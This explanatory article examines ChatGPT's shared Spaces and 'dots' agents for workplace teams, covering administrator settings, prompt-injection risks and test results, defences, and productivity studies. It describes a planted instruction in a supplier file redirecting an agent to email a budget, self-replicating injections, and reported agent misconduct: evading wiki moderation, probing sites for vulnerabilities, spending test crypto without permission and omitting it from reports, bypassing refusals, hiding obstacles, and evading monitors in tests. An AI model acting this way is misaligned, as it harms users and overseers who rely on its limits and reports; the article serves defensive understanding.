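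Since October, users have been able to take the modest precaution of hiding a chat behind a PIN. While the chat is locked, Library hides the files uploaded or created in it, and the user can open them only in that chat. If Ana analysed salaries in a locked chat, she would be less likely to pick the file by mistake in another conversation. But if she reset her PIN, she would permanently lose any files that only the old PIN protected.

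### What administrators must switch on

Sharing in Enterprise began as an opt-in preview, so members could create pages before they could share them. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Enterprise Admin Checklist* (2026), compiled in early October, lists the defaults for sharing and related features.

| Feature in Enterprise | Default in early October | What an administrator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing pages and spaces | Opt-in preview | Join the preview and set sharing permissions for the workspace and for each role |
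| Company connections for teams | None | Create each connection |
| Team tasks | Unavailable without permissions and approved connections | Grant the permissions and approve the connections |
| @ChatGPT | Not installed | Install it, with approval from the Slack or Microsoft Teams administrator |
| Connected apps in ChatGPT Sites | Off for each plugin | Allow their use plugin by plugin |
| Dots | Off | Enable the beta |

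Dots became opt-out in November. If sharing is still opt-in, a company that left its settings unchanged all autumn could have employees with dots but no shared pages to use them on.

The checklist, which also draws on OpenAI's separate release notes for Business, lists team sharing, team tasks and @ChatGPT for that plan too. Business customers may therefore have these functions, even though OpenAI's Enterprise notes mention only Enterprise.

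Since 8 October, Enterprise administrators have been able to make a plugin available to one role and disable it for another, so the finance department could have an accounting plugin that nobody else can use. They can also stop employees from connecting work accounts to a personal ChatGPT account, according to OpenAI. This addresses a serious gap, because an employee who connects the company's Google Drive to a personal Pro account takes the material outside the organisation's ChatGPT settings. The restriction covers new connections to supported apps, so administrators still need to check for existing ones.

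Business administrators can manage membership and apps, but they can't disable shared links to chats for the whole company, as Enterprise administrators can.

### Data residency and audit logs

Some organisations need OpenAI to store their data in a particular country or region, an arrangement called data residency. In October, Business and Enterprise workspaces that keep their data in Canada or the United Arab Emirates did not yet have Spaces, Digital Matters reported.

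OpenAI may store a document in one region and process its text in another. For example, GPT-6.1 Terra, one of the models in ChatGPT Work, doesn't support processing within the UAE. New ChatGPT Sites follow the workspace's storage region only if it is the United States or the European Union, so a company with its data in another region could move some of it abroad by rebuilding a page as a site.

In eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces, authorised administrators can use OpenAI's Compliance Platform to retrieve app activity and conversations, including conversations that employees have locked. An employer may therefore be able to read an Enterprise employee's chat that coworkers can't see. Administrators can also export or delete Library files. Business administrators don't automatically get access to members' private chats.

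OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes encryption of stored data and data in transit, and an option for some customers to control their own keys. Encryption makes it harder for an outsider to read the salary file, but Ben can still read it because he has permission to open the page.

The logs would be more useful in his case. App-activity records can include the request to an app and information about its response, so an investigator might be able to confirm that Ana's ChatGPT read the salary file, and when. But OpenAI's description of these records doesn't mention who viewed a page, so the investigator might still have to ask Ben whether he saw the figure.

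## What can go wrong when agents read and write shared documents?

Ana's ChatGPT was doing what she had asked when it put a salary figure where Ben could read it, and nobody meant any harm. But an outsider can plant text in a document to misdirect an agent. Even without an attacker, an agent can do more than its user wanted, or copy a mistake onto a page where other people's agents pick it up.

### How text on a page can redirect an agent

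Suppose Ben adds a supplier's price list to the launch space, and the list contains an instruction for AI assistants to email the team's budget to an outside address. When Ana asks her dot to compare prices, it has to read the list, and it might also follow the instruction. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read.

A language model receives its developer's rules, Ana's request and the price list as one long sequence of text. Markers show where each part came from, and training teaches the model to give Ana's request priority over the supplier's text. But the model applies that priority through the same learned process it uses to interpret everything else, so it usually follows it but isn't guaranteed to. Programmers can build an ordinary database that stores whatever a customer types and never runs it as a command, but language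 models have no equally firm separation between data and instructions.

Many instructions in Spaces documents are legitimate, so a rule to ignore them all wouldn't work. Coworkers tag ChatGPT in comments to request changes, and a page might state that all prices must include tax. The model has to judge whose instructions to follow, and an attacker can imitate a coworker.

An agent is most exposed to data theft when it reads text from other people, has access to private information and can send information out. If Ana's dot couldn't open the budget, the line in the price list couldn't make the dot leak it. The budget would also stay inside the company if the dot couldn't send email or write anywhere an outsider can read. A dot with several connected apps may have all three abilities. Even without email, it could leak the budget by pasting it onto a page that the supplier's consultant is allowed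 to read.

The Decoder lists shared documents among the places where attackers can hide instructions, along with emails, calendar invitations and websites. It also describes an attack, discovered by OpenAI's automated tester, in which a malicious email got an agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. Such an attack can do damage without stealing anything. OpenAI wrote that the agent in its Atlas browser becomes a more valuable target as it gets more done.

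### Flaws in workplace assistants

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that an attacker could have taken a company's data without any employee clicking on anything. Training staff not to click on suspicious links wouldn't have helped, because the assistant read the malicious content itself. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

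ChatGPT has had similar problems. In 2025, outside researchers told OpenAI about an attack that worked in half of their tests when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a process for new employees. In July 2026, *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a flaw in the tool for building workspace agents. An attacker could have used a single phishing link to create a malicious agent inside a company. That is worse than misleading ChatGPT in one conversation, because coworkers tend to trust an agent they find in their own workspace.

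A planted instruction can also spread. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, had found instructions that agents copied into their own emails and files, as a computer worm does. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) notes that this happened in simulations and that OpenAI saw no effects outside them. OpenAI's response is to train future models against such attacks. Ana's dot could in principle copy such text from the price list into the launch plan, where Ben's dot would read it as a colleague's work.

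### How often attacks succeed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the most detailed public tests of dots. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's rules, while an indirect attack uses an instruction in someone else's content, such as a shared page.

| Test | Model or agent | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's direct attacks | GPT-6 Astra | Resisted 99.99% | OpenAI |
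| OpenAI's indirect attacks | GPT-6 Astra | Resisted 99.79% | OpenAI |
| Indirect attacks | GPT-6 Sol | Resisted 97.13% | Cross |
| 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts per scenario | GPT-6 Astra | At least one success in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios | OpenAI |
| The same Gray Swan attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | At least one success in an estimated 27.0% | OpenAI |
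| 16,600 malicious emails mixed with ordinary ones | Dots | No successes | OpenAI |
| 2,638 attempts that an automated attacker refined after each failure | Dots | No successes | OpenAI |

For a team, the figures on indirect attacks matter most. Models have resisted direct attacks better than indirect ones for some time, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported the same gap for the previous generation in August.

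A resistance rate of 99.79% per attempt gives less protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 19% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it helps explain why Gray Swan's figure for 15 attempts looks so much worse than OpenAI's figure for one. Gray Swan also selected its attacks and counted different outcomes.

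No attack on dots succeeded in a test of 100 simulated inboxes, each of which received 334 ordinary emails and 166 attacks. Some of the attacks tried to divert payments or extract private information. In the runs that OpenAI inspected, dots commonly flagged suspicious requests and checked with the user. Attacks could still succeed in up to about 3% of inboxes like these, because the test covered only 100.

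The tests covered a narrow range of attacks and models. The attacker was a version of GPT-Red, and OpenAI had used the same approach to train Astra, so an attacker using different methods might succeed more often. The automated tests delivered attacks by email rather than through a shared page. They also tested dots running on Astra, but OpenAI now sends some of a dot's tasks to less demanding models. If the two tests of indirect attacks are comparable, these attacks succeed against GPT-6 Sol about fourteen times as often as against Astra.

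OpenAI also had people attack dots by hand, often while impersonating coworkers. All their attempts to send data from an OpenAI address to a Gmail address failed. Early testing revealed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its confirmation rules and found that this solved the problem in the scenarios it retested. It acknowledges that some known vulnerabilities remain, but says that exploiting them typically took a lot of preparation along with either advanced techniques or a very permissive request from the user. Ana can avoid permissive requests by writing "Compare these prices and show me the result" instead of "deal with anything the suppliers send", which gives an attacker fewer opportunities.

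### Agents that do more than they should

An agent can overreach even when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI attributes much of this behaviour in programming work to the agent being eager to finish the task and reading the user's instructions too generously, assuming it may do whatever nobody has explicitly forbidden.

Several incidents in 2026 fit this description:

- OpenAI agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and evaded its moderation, according to Townsend (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*. That is roughly 165 to 200 edits a day, more than a volunteer moderator could reasonably check by hand.
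- Agents looked for security weaknesses in the websites of data providers while they were fetching public data. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*, attributes the finding to the research organisation Transluce. Kovacs also reports that Australia disclosed an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to non-public government information.
- An OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission, then left the spending out of its report, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*.

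The first two reports appeared before OpenAI launched dots and Space on 29 September, so customers' dots can't have caused those incidents. Ofonagoro's report came later but concerns a research agent. These incidents don't show how often a dot oversteps in an office. The wiki is the closest parallel to a shared page, because agents kept editing material that others were responsible for.

OpenAI's tests of dots come closer to office work. In one, a dot completed an initial task, then five or ten related tasks, and then a final one, while its permissions changed along the way. Often nobody told it about the change, and it had to infer the new limits from business records and earlier decisions. OpenAI recorded moderate violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks or editing a shared document, in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. It found no severe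 violations.

A team using Spaces should expect these mistakes. Ana might let her dot edit the German launch plan on Monday and give it ten other jobs during the week. By Friday, the dot could treat Monday's permission as covering the French plan, which belongs to a colleague, and edit that too. Even if the edit were correct, the dot would have changed the colleague's page without asking.

Dots did much better when the limits were explicit. In a separate test, OpenAI changed the conditions halfway through a task. Dots passed 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which OpenAI explicitly changed their permissions. The four failures involved some ambiguity about what was allowed. It therefore makes sense for Ana to name the page and the permitted changes each time she assigns a task, and to tell the dot when a permission ends. Allowing the model more reasoning also improved its results in the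 longest series of tasks.

Agents also don't always stop when they see a warning or are refused access. When this happened in a simulated workplace, GPT-6 Astra looked for another way to finish the task in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving Astra more simulated time, as a dot would have, made little difference. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without its additional safeguards. Still, a dot that can't open a folder may try to finish the task another way instead of reporting the problem and stopping.

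### Errors that nobody notices

The supplier in the earlier example offered fifteen thousand boxes, but the meeting notes recorded fifty thousand. Suppose nobody corrects the notes. Ben asks his ChatGPT to estimate storage costs, and it takes the quantity from the notes. A colleague's dot then copies his estimate into the budget. A week later, Ana wonders about the quantity and asks her ChatGPT to check. It finds fifty thousand boxes in the notes, and a storage estimate and budget that match.

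All three pages go back to one misheard word. They look like independent confirmation because different people's agents wrote them. Each copy also leaves out some of the doubt about the original. Ben, who was on the call, might have remembered that the number seemed high, but the person reading the budget wouldn't know that.

Nobody attacked the team and no agent exceeded its permissions, so a security check has little to detect. The test closest to this situation gave dots misleading notifications and measured whether they checked the underlying evidence before acting. OpenAI found no misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks, which suggests that dots will often catch a claim that the available records contradict. But in the example, every available record repeats the error, and OpenAI deleted the audio after the call.

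Some evidence suggests that a bad passage written by one AI can affect a later one. When a long task exceeds the text a model can handle at once, the model may write a summary and continue from that. *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that some OpenAI models in training put unauthorised instructions into these summaries. OpenAI found 27 such summaries in one training run of an unreleased model, and at least one instruction changed what the model did afterwards. Popular AI argues that shared files carry the same risk, since a later agent may read and trust them too. The case involved instructions rather than wrong facts, and they were passed along within a single task rather than between coworkers, so it suggests that errors could spread this way but doesn't show how fast they would spread in an office.

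An omission can be as misleading as a false statement. Suppose Ana's dot can't open this week's production schedule, so it fills in the dates from last week's without telling her. The page will look up to date, and Ana won't know that she needs to find the current schedule.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, in two tests. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex greatly reduced the omissions. A model can therefore act more carefully while disclosing less about what it couldn't do, and users are more likely to notice the improvement in its actions.

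The longer-term trend is better. In an older test, OpenAI gave models questions that normally require a web search but made the search tool unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in 77.8% of its answers, compared with 1.6% to 3.3% for GPT-6 Astra, depending on the settings. Because it's unclear which model runs a dot, users can't tell which of these results applies to theirs. Ana can ask her dot to end every update with a list of the sources it opened and the ones it couldn't. For important numbers, a link to the supplier's own email is better than a link to another page in the space, because the next agent can check the original.

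### What each defence can prevent

The same safeguard can work well against one problem and do almost nothing about another.

| Defence | Planted instructions | Overreach | Unnoticed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only background research | Prevents changes and messages through connected apps during that research | Prevents unrequested changes during that research | Doesn't stop a dot from reading an error and using it in a later task |
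| Approval by the user | Helps if the request shows what will go to whom | Helps if the dot recognises that it needs permission | Helps only if the user checks the facts |
| Fewer connected apps | Limits what an attacker can reach | Limits what the dot can change | Can leave gaps in the dot's information |
| Automated review and monitoring | Can block a disclosure or payment | Works less well when permission is ambiguous | Has little reason to stop a plausible but wrong number |
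| Activity records | Help an investigator trace what happened | Show the steps the dot took | May help someone find the original source |

Limiting connections is the most dependable defence against data theft, because it doesn't require the model to recognise an attack. An agent without access to Ana's budget can't send it to anyone. However, administrators need to check more than one setting, because according to OpenAI, blocking an app's direct actions doesn't necessarily limit what ChatGPT can retrieve from data it has already synced from that app.

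eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes two stricter measures that OpenAI announced in February. Lockdown Mode restricts functions that attackers could use to extract data, and "Elevated Risk" labels warn users about certain functions before they use them. OpenAI's help article *Elevated Risk labels* acknowledges that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the risks of some network functions.

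Dots' access to websites needs separate limits. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that a dot stays signed in to a site until the session expires, so the user doesn't have to approve a login at every visit. Clearing the cookies in the dot's cloud browser signs it out. Users can also make the dot ask before it opens a new site. The user must take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money.

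Automated review catches some of what people miss. To test it, OpenAI took records of its employees' dots and altered them so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the sentence giving the user's permission. It made 30 cases in each of six categories. The automated reviewer generally did well but was somewhat weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. Shared pages produce many cases like that, because being allowed to edit a page doesn't mean that its other authors agree to a particular change.

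A monitor that can see what an agent does is more useful than one that relies on the agent's account of it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which some monitors read. In tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, it almost never escaped a monitor that could see its full record of reasoning and actions, though it sometimes avoided the highest-priority alert, which pages OpenAI's security team.

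### Approval fatigue

People who receive many similar requests start approving them without reading them. Ana may spend two minutes on her dot's first proposed edit and two seconds on its fortieth, especially if the previous thirty-nine were fine. She can then approve an edit without noticing that it contains a planted instruction or a wrong date.

Hospitals have long had this problem with software that warns doctors when a prescription might be dangerous, for example because two drugs interact. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many of those decisions were justified, since the warnings often didn't matter for the patient, but people who keep seeing useless warnings learn to dismiss useful ones too. The percentages don't carry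 over to dots, because doctors aren't approving an agent's work, but office workers have no obvious advantage over doctors in paying attention.

It is unclear from OpenAI's own tests how much approvals help. In difficult simulated office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol produced harmful or unauthorised outcomes 18.8% of the time, which fell to 8.0% when OpenAI gave it rules about when to ask for confirmation. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the newer model. The tests didn't measure whether a tired person would read the confirmation requests.

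Automated review can partly relieve fatigue by handling routine decisions without bothering the user. A reviewer that refused too much could also irritate users, so OpenAI ran it on 5,000 ordinary requests from employees to see how many it would block. Users who want fewer approval requests may be tempted to loosen the rules too far. Xcelcor notes that a dot's browser has an "Always allow" setting for websites, which OpenAI advises against.

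Proposed changes to a shared plan would probably get more attention if they were grouped into one daily request, with any new date, price or recipient at the top, than if they were sent as twenty separate messages. It also helps to have a second person approve payments and messages to clients, as long as that person doesn't approve them automatically because Ana already has.

### Are the controls enough?

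OpenAI argues that no single safeguard has to be perfect. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, describes a combination of better-behaved models, isolated environments, safeguards that block actions, monitoring and the disclosure of incidents. OpenAI (2026) had described a similar approach in May for its own use of the programming agent Codex, which includes limiting what agents can access, requiring human approval for some actions and keeping records. An attack on a dot would have to get past several of these safeguards. OpenAI judged the remaining vulnerabilities hard enough to exploit that it could release dots, and the tests with malicious emails support that judgement for ordinary attacks. However, according to Xcelcor, OpenAI's help pages state that its defences against planted instructions reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it".

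Critics doubt that adding layers of protection can make up for a model that can't reliably separate text from instructions. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told Fortune (2025) that searching for weaknesses catches obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic". Eriksen wanted much clearer limits on what such systems may do and whose instructions they should follow. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) complained that OpenAI had launched its Atlas browser with few details about how it was addressing prompt injection, although the company's security chief later posted more. Both were discussing the browser a year before dots existed. Models have become much more resistant since then, but OpenAI still acknowledges the problem they identified.

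People also disagree about how well GPT-6 Astra behaves. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's system card includes independent tests in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software. OpenAI left these results out of its launch announcement. Socket sells security products, so it benefits from such worries, but the findings appear in OpenAI's own system card.

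Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* argues that companies will be tempted to make data controls easier to bypass, because agents become more useful as they get access to more data. Teams face the same temptation, since a dot that can read everything saves Ana from answering questions about where things are, and each new connection seems reasonable when she adds it.

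The critics have the stronger case when an agent reads outsiders' text, has access to confidential information and can send messages. Even a small failure rate matters then, because an attacker can choose when to attack and keep trying, and a company can't retrieve a budget once a competitor has it. OpenAI's controls seem adequate for a dot that tidies a team's internal notes, where the most likely failure is an unwanted edit. For the price list, Ana could ask ChatGPT to compare the figures in a chat with no connected apps and copy the result into the plan herself. This would take a few more minutes, but a line hidden in the supplier's file couldn't expose the budget because ChatGPT wouldn't have access to it.

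## Does working this way help teams?

Precautions such as a separate chat for the price list take a few minutes each time. Whether a team is still better off depends on how much time Spaces and dots save, and there is little direct evidence on that. Most of it is journalists' accounts of trying the products, usually on their own work.

### What early users report

Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, reviewed the September launch for the publication Every after using a dot named Boo for a few days. Boo sorted incoming emails and Slack requests. When Shipper was moving a flight, Boo warned that the new time would clash with a meeting request still unread in Slack. But Boo also dropped messages, frequently had problems with permissions and often failed to connect to the browser inside ChatGPT. Shipper and Boo both got confused about whether Boo should work on its own computer, in that browser or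 in a separate chat. Shipper had come to use ChatGPT mainly through Boo, but found the dot too buggy to recommend and suggested waiting a week or two.

Space did better in the same review. Shipper wrote the article in it and thought it could easily replace an older document editor. A dot's edits appear very slowly when it works on a Google Doc through its browser, and pages in Space don't have that lag. This speed is a more concrete benefit than having AI "inside" the workspace, though a team would notice it only if agents did much of its editing.

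*OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) describes an easier time with permissions that same week. The dot asked for access to a tool when a task first needed it, and the requests didn't feel like annoying interruptions. But all of the dot's work ran together in one long conversation, which Voorhees couldn't search. Moving written work from that conversation into a space helped, although Space was "a bit buggy" too.

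Two reviews in December were more positive. Ortiz had rarely found a helpful use for an agent before trying a dot, and was amazed by what it flagged. Barlow reported in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* that a dot had already spotted something Barlow had missed.

Shipper, Ortiz and Barlow all valued a dot for noticing something without being asked. But people remember good catches, and we can't tell from a few examples how many useless notifications the dots also sent. The catches also concerned one person's affairs rather than a page that several people maintain.

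Ortiz described the launch as generally well received but gave no figures for how many people use dots or keep using them. OpenAI probably has these figures, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Ortiz that a limited release would help the company learn how people use the product.

None of these reviewers ran a controlled comparison between teams with Space and similar teams without it. Space was less than ten weeks old in early December, so nobody could have finished a six-month trial like the Microsoft Copilot one described below. Until someone does, the better evidence comes from experiments with other tools.

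### One person and one AI on a shared canvas

The experiment that most resembles working on a page in Space is in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025, revised October 2026). Ju and Aral recruited 2,234 Americans online and randomly paired each with another person or an AI agent. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as possible for a think tank's annual report. Both partners could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images on a shared canvas, and they saw each other's changes immediately.

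People paired with an AI produced 50% more ads per worker than people paired with another person. Human pairs still produced more ads in total because they had two workers. For example, if each person in a human pair made four ads, the pair would make eight, while one person with an AI would make six. The AI therefore replaced part of a colleague's output, but not all of it.

Independent raters scored the text of the human-AI ads about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the images about 0.1 points lower. The human-AI ads were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them almost five million times. They found no significant overall difference between the two kinds of team in clicks, cost per click or the time readers spent on the report.

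People with an AI partner also sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits, which is roughly how someone works in a Space when they ask ChatGPT for changes instead of typing them. Participants who delegated more of the writing got better-rated text but submitted fewer ads. Ju and Aral didn't assign people to delegate more or less, so less engaged participants may have chosen to delegate more.

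Nobody in the experiment worked alone without AI, so some of the 50% could come from not having to negotiate with a stranger rather than from the AI's help. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and today's models would probably do better, particularly with images.

For a team considering Spaces, the bigger gap is that each AI worked with only one person, so there was no third person whose paragraph it could overwrite. Each AI could also see the whole conversation about the work, which no coworker's ChatGPT can do in a space.

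### AI as a substitute for a colleague

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) gave 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble real product development problems. They randomly assigned each person to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it.

This is stronger evidence than an online advertising task provides, because the participants were professionals doing work their employer cared about. It supports giving people AI more than it supports giving them a shared place to use it, since an individual with AI who performs as well as a team might need less collaboration rather than a better tool for it. A manager could take the result as a reason to put one person on the launch plan instead of two.

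Developing a product idea also differs from maintaining a document. Even an excellent launch plan can be out of date within days, and most of the work of maintaining it is finding out what has changed and who needs to know.

### Six months with Copilot

The largest workplace trial comes closer to ordinary office routine. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot at firms in several industries, in which a random half of the workers received access. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but random assignment and records of computer use leave less room for favorable bias than a customer survey would.

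Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week on email* summarises the 2026 update, which covers 7,137 workers at 66 firms. In the second half of the trial, workers who used Copilot spent about two fewer hours a week on email, or roughly 17% less. Among everyone offered access, including the fifth who didn't use it, the reduction was about 1.4 hours, or 12%. The lower figure is more useful for planning if a company is buying seats for a whole department, since it pays for the unused seats too.

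Time spent on email doesn't measure output, and the researchers found no clear change in the number or kind of tasks people did. Workers may have used the saved hours to do better work or to finish earlier, since they also worked less outside regular hours.

Dillon and colleagues also found in 2025 that people with Copilot completed documents moderately faster but didn't spend significantly less time in meetings. They concluded that AI had mainly changed behaviour that people could change on their own. Ana can answer her email faster without consulting anyone, but she can't shorten the Tuesday meeting unless the others agree that the page makes half of it unnecessary.

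This finding matters more for Space than the hours saved, because Space is meant to help with work that needs coordination. Copilot may have changed little about that work because it mostly helped one person at a time, in which case a shared page with agents might do better. Or groups may change their habits slowly whatever software they have. The trial can't show which explanation is right, but I lean towards the second for a team that adopts Space without dropping any meetings or reports.

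*Microsoft Copilot Study* (Ticong, 2025) describes a smaller British pilot, in which the Department for Business and Trade issued 1,000 Copilot licences from October to December 2024 and evaluated them through usage data, diaries and interviews. Staff were largely satisfied, but the department found no evidence of productivity gains. That doesn't prove there were none, and three months is short. Still, people can like an assistant without getting more done, which is a reason for caution about the reviews of dots, because the reviewers mainly reported that they liked theirs.

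### When every person has an agent

All of those experiments gave AI to individuals. With dots, several people's agents may work on the same material. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this kind of arrangement in 77 simulated scenarios. In each, several users wanted something from a shared resource that couldn't satisfy them all. Either one agent served everyone, or each user had a separate agent. In the main comparison, the separate agents could message one another.

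The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, one of five models in the study.

| What the users shared | What counted as success | One agent for everyone | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for research jobs | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue of software changes before a release | Value of changes included, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
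| A fully booked clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| A group food order or trip booking | One user's specific request honoured | About twice the rate of separate agents | About half the rate of the single agent |

The reasons differed. With the computing budget, many agents never did anything, especially in larger groups. Among agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the share that ever acted fell from 82% in groups of four to 25% in groups of sixteen. GPT agents also often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement. The group usually scored higher when this happened, so a measure of total output would reward behaviour that coworkers would resent.

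In the clinic, separate agents did much worse than the single agent when information arrived in pieces. When patients gave all the facts in one call, separate agents on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 92.8% of cases and the single agent in 96.8%. When the same facts came in over several calls, the separate agents' success rate fell to 56.9%, while the single agent's fell only to 92.6%. News about a product launch usually arrives in pieces too, with a delay mentioned in Slack and the reason for it in someone's email.

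The clearest lesson for a shared page comes from the group orders, in which one user would ask for something that affected the others, such as paying more than an even share. The request reached the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of cases, but the agent had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%, because it often went ahead before reading its messages. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a technical block that stopped the agent from ordering until it had read all its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request 73% of the time with the block, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun without it. Letting only one lead agent place the order made almost no difference.

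### When agents divide up one job

Agents can also neglect things when they all work towards the same goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient.

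The researchers made it impossible to meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each to meet the safety goal. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up to reduce cost, and teams usually gave up more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

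To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. Team members tested the finished program as a whole less often, so they were less likely to discover that it would miss sick patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it, since the fault might lie in somebody else's module. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. They explained much less of the gap in a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, where the gap was also smaller (3 to 17 points).

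Group chat and mutual review didn't reliably help. Making one agent the safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, often helped, but the benefit varied across models. The most dependable fix was to have a safety lead and also give every agent a written safety specification at the start. Using a more capable model didn't reliably help either, since Mythos Preview had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on news.

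### How far this applies to dots

Neither study tested dots or pages in Space. Both left agents to work without people correcting them along the way. Both also built conflicts into the tasks, whereas most edits to a launch plan involve no conflict. Neither study used the model behind dots at launch. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models, and the OpenAI models in the other study were older.

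The single agent that served everyone also had the advantage of seeing every user's request, which an office may not want to allow. To serve Ana and Ben equally well, an agent would need her salary data and his supplier emails, and the team would lose the privacy that separate agents provide. A team task or @ChatGPT could partly fill this role using a company account, but only for information that everyone involved may see.

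With those reservations, *Worse Together* seems the better guide to Ana's and Ben's dots, because each dot works for a different person. The launch date counts as a shared resource because the page can hold only one. A dot could also update the page before reading Ben's comment explaining why the date is wrong, much as the ordering agents acted too soon. Ana can tell her dot to read the current page and every open comment before each change. A block built into Space would probably be more dependable, because in the group orders, written rules against overriding others and ordering too early helped, but the separate agents still did much worse than the single one.

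Instructions worked much better in the clinic. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients the same day, to act on relevant information whoever supplied it, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. The instructions addressed specific mistakes the agents had been making. A team can learn what mistakes to address only by looking at what goes wrong on its own pages.

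The clinic results also give some support to the idea of a shared page. Agents there could all read the same patient notes and calendar. For every model except one, agents that couldn't message each other did as well as or better than agents that could. A well-kept page might therefore replace some of the messages between a team's dots, and between its people.

*Aligning AI Teams* is more relevant when coworkers split a page into sections. If Ana's dot maintains the dates and Ben's maintains the budget, each section can be right while the plan no longer works, because the new date falls after the money runs out. A team could borrow the paper's remedy by writing its fixed conditions at the top of the page and naming one person to read the whole plan every week. A person suits this role better than a dot because a dot that can change anyone's work, as the safety lead in the experiment could,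 may overstep.

### When does an update pay for itself?

An example with invented figures shows what the time savings depend on. A team's agents make 20 updates a week to shared pages. Each update saves someone 6 minutes of writing but takes 2 minutes to check. Each mistake that the check misses takes 30 minutes to repair.

Without mistakes, the team gains 4 minutes per update, or 80 minutes a week. If 5% of updates go wrong, that is one a week on average, and the repair reduces the gain to 50 minutes. The team breaks even when repairs use up the whole 80 minutes:

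error rate at break-even = (minutes saved − minutes of checking) ÷ minutes of repair = (6 − 2) ÷ 30 ≈ 13%

The number of updates drops out of the formula. A team that loses time on 20 updates will lose more on 200.

| Change to the assumptions | Weekly result at a 5% error rate | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gains 50 minutes | 13.3% |
| Each update saves 10 minutes | Gains 130 minutes | 26.7% |
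| Checking takes 4 minutes | Gains 10 minutes | 6.7% |
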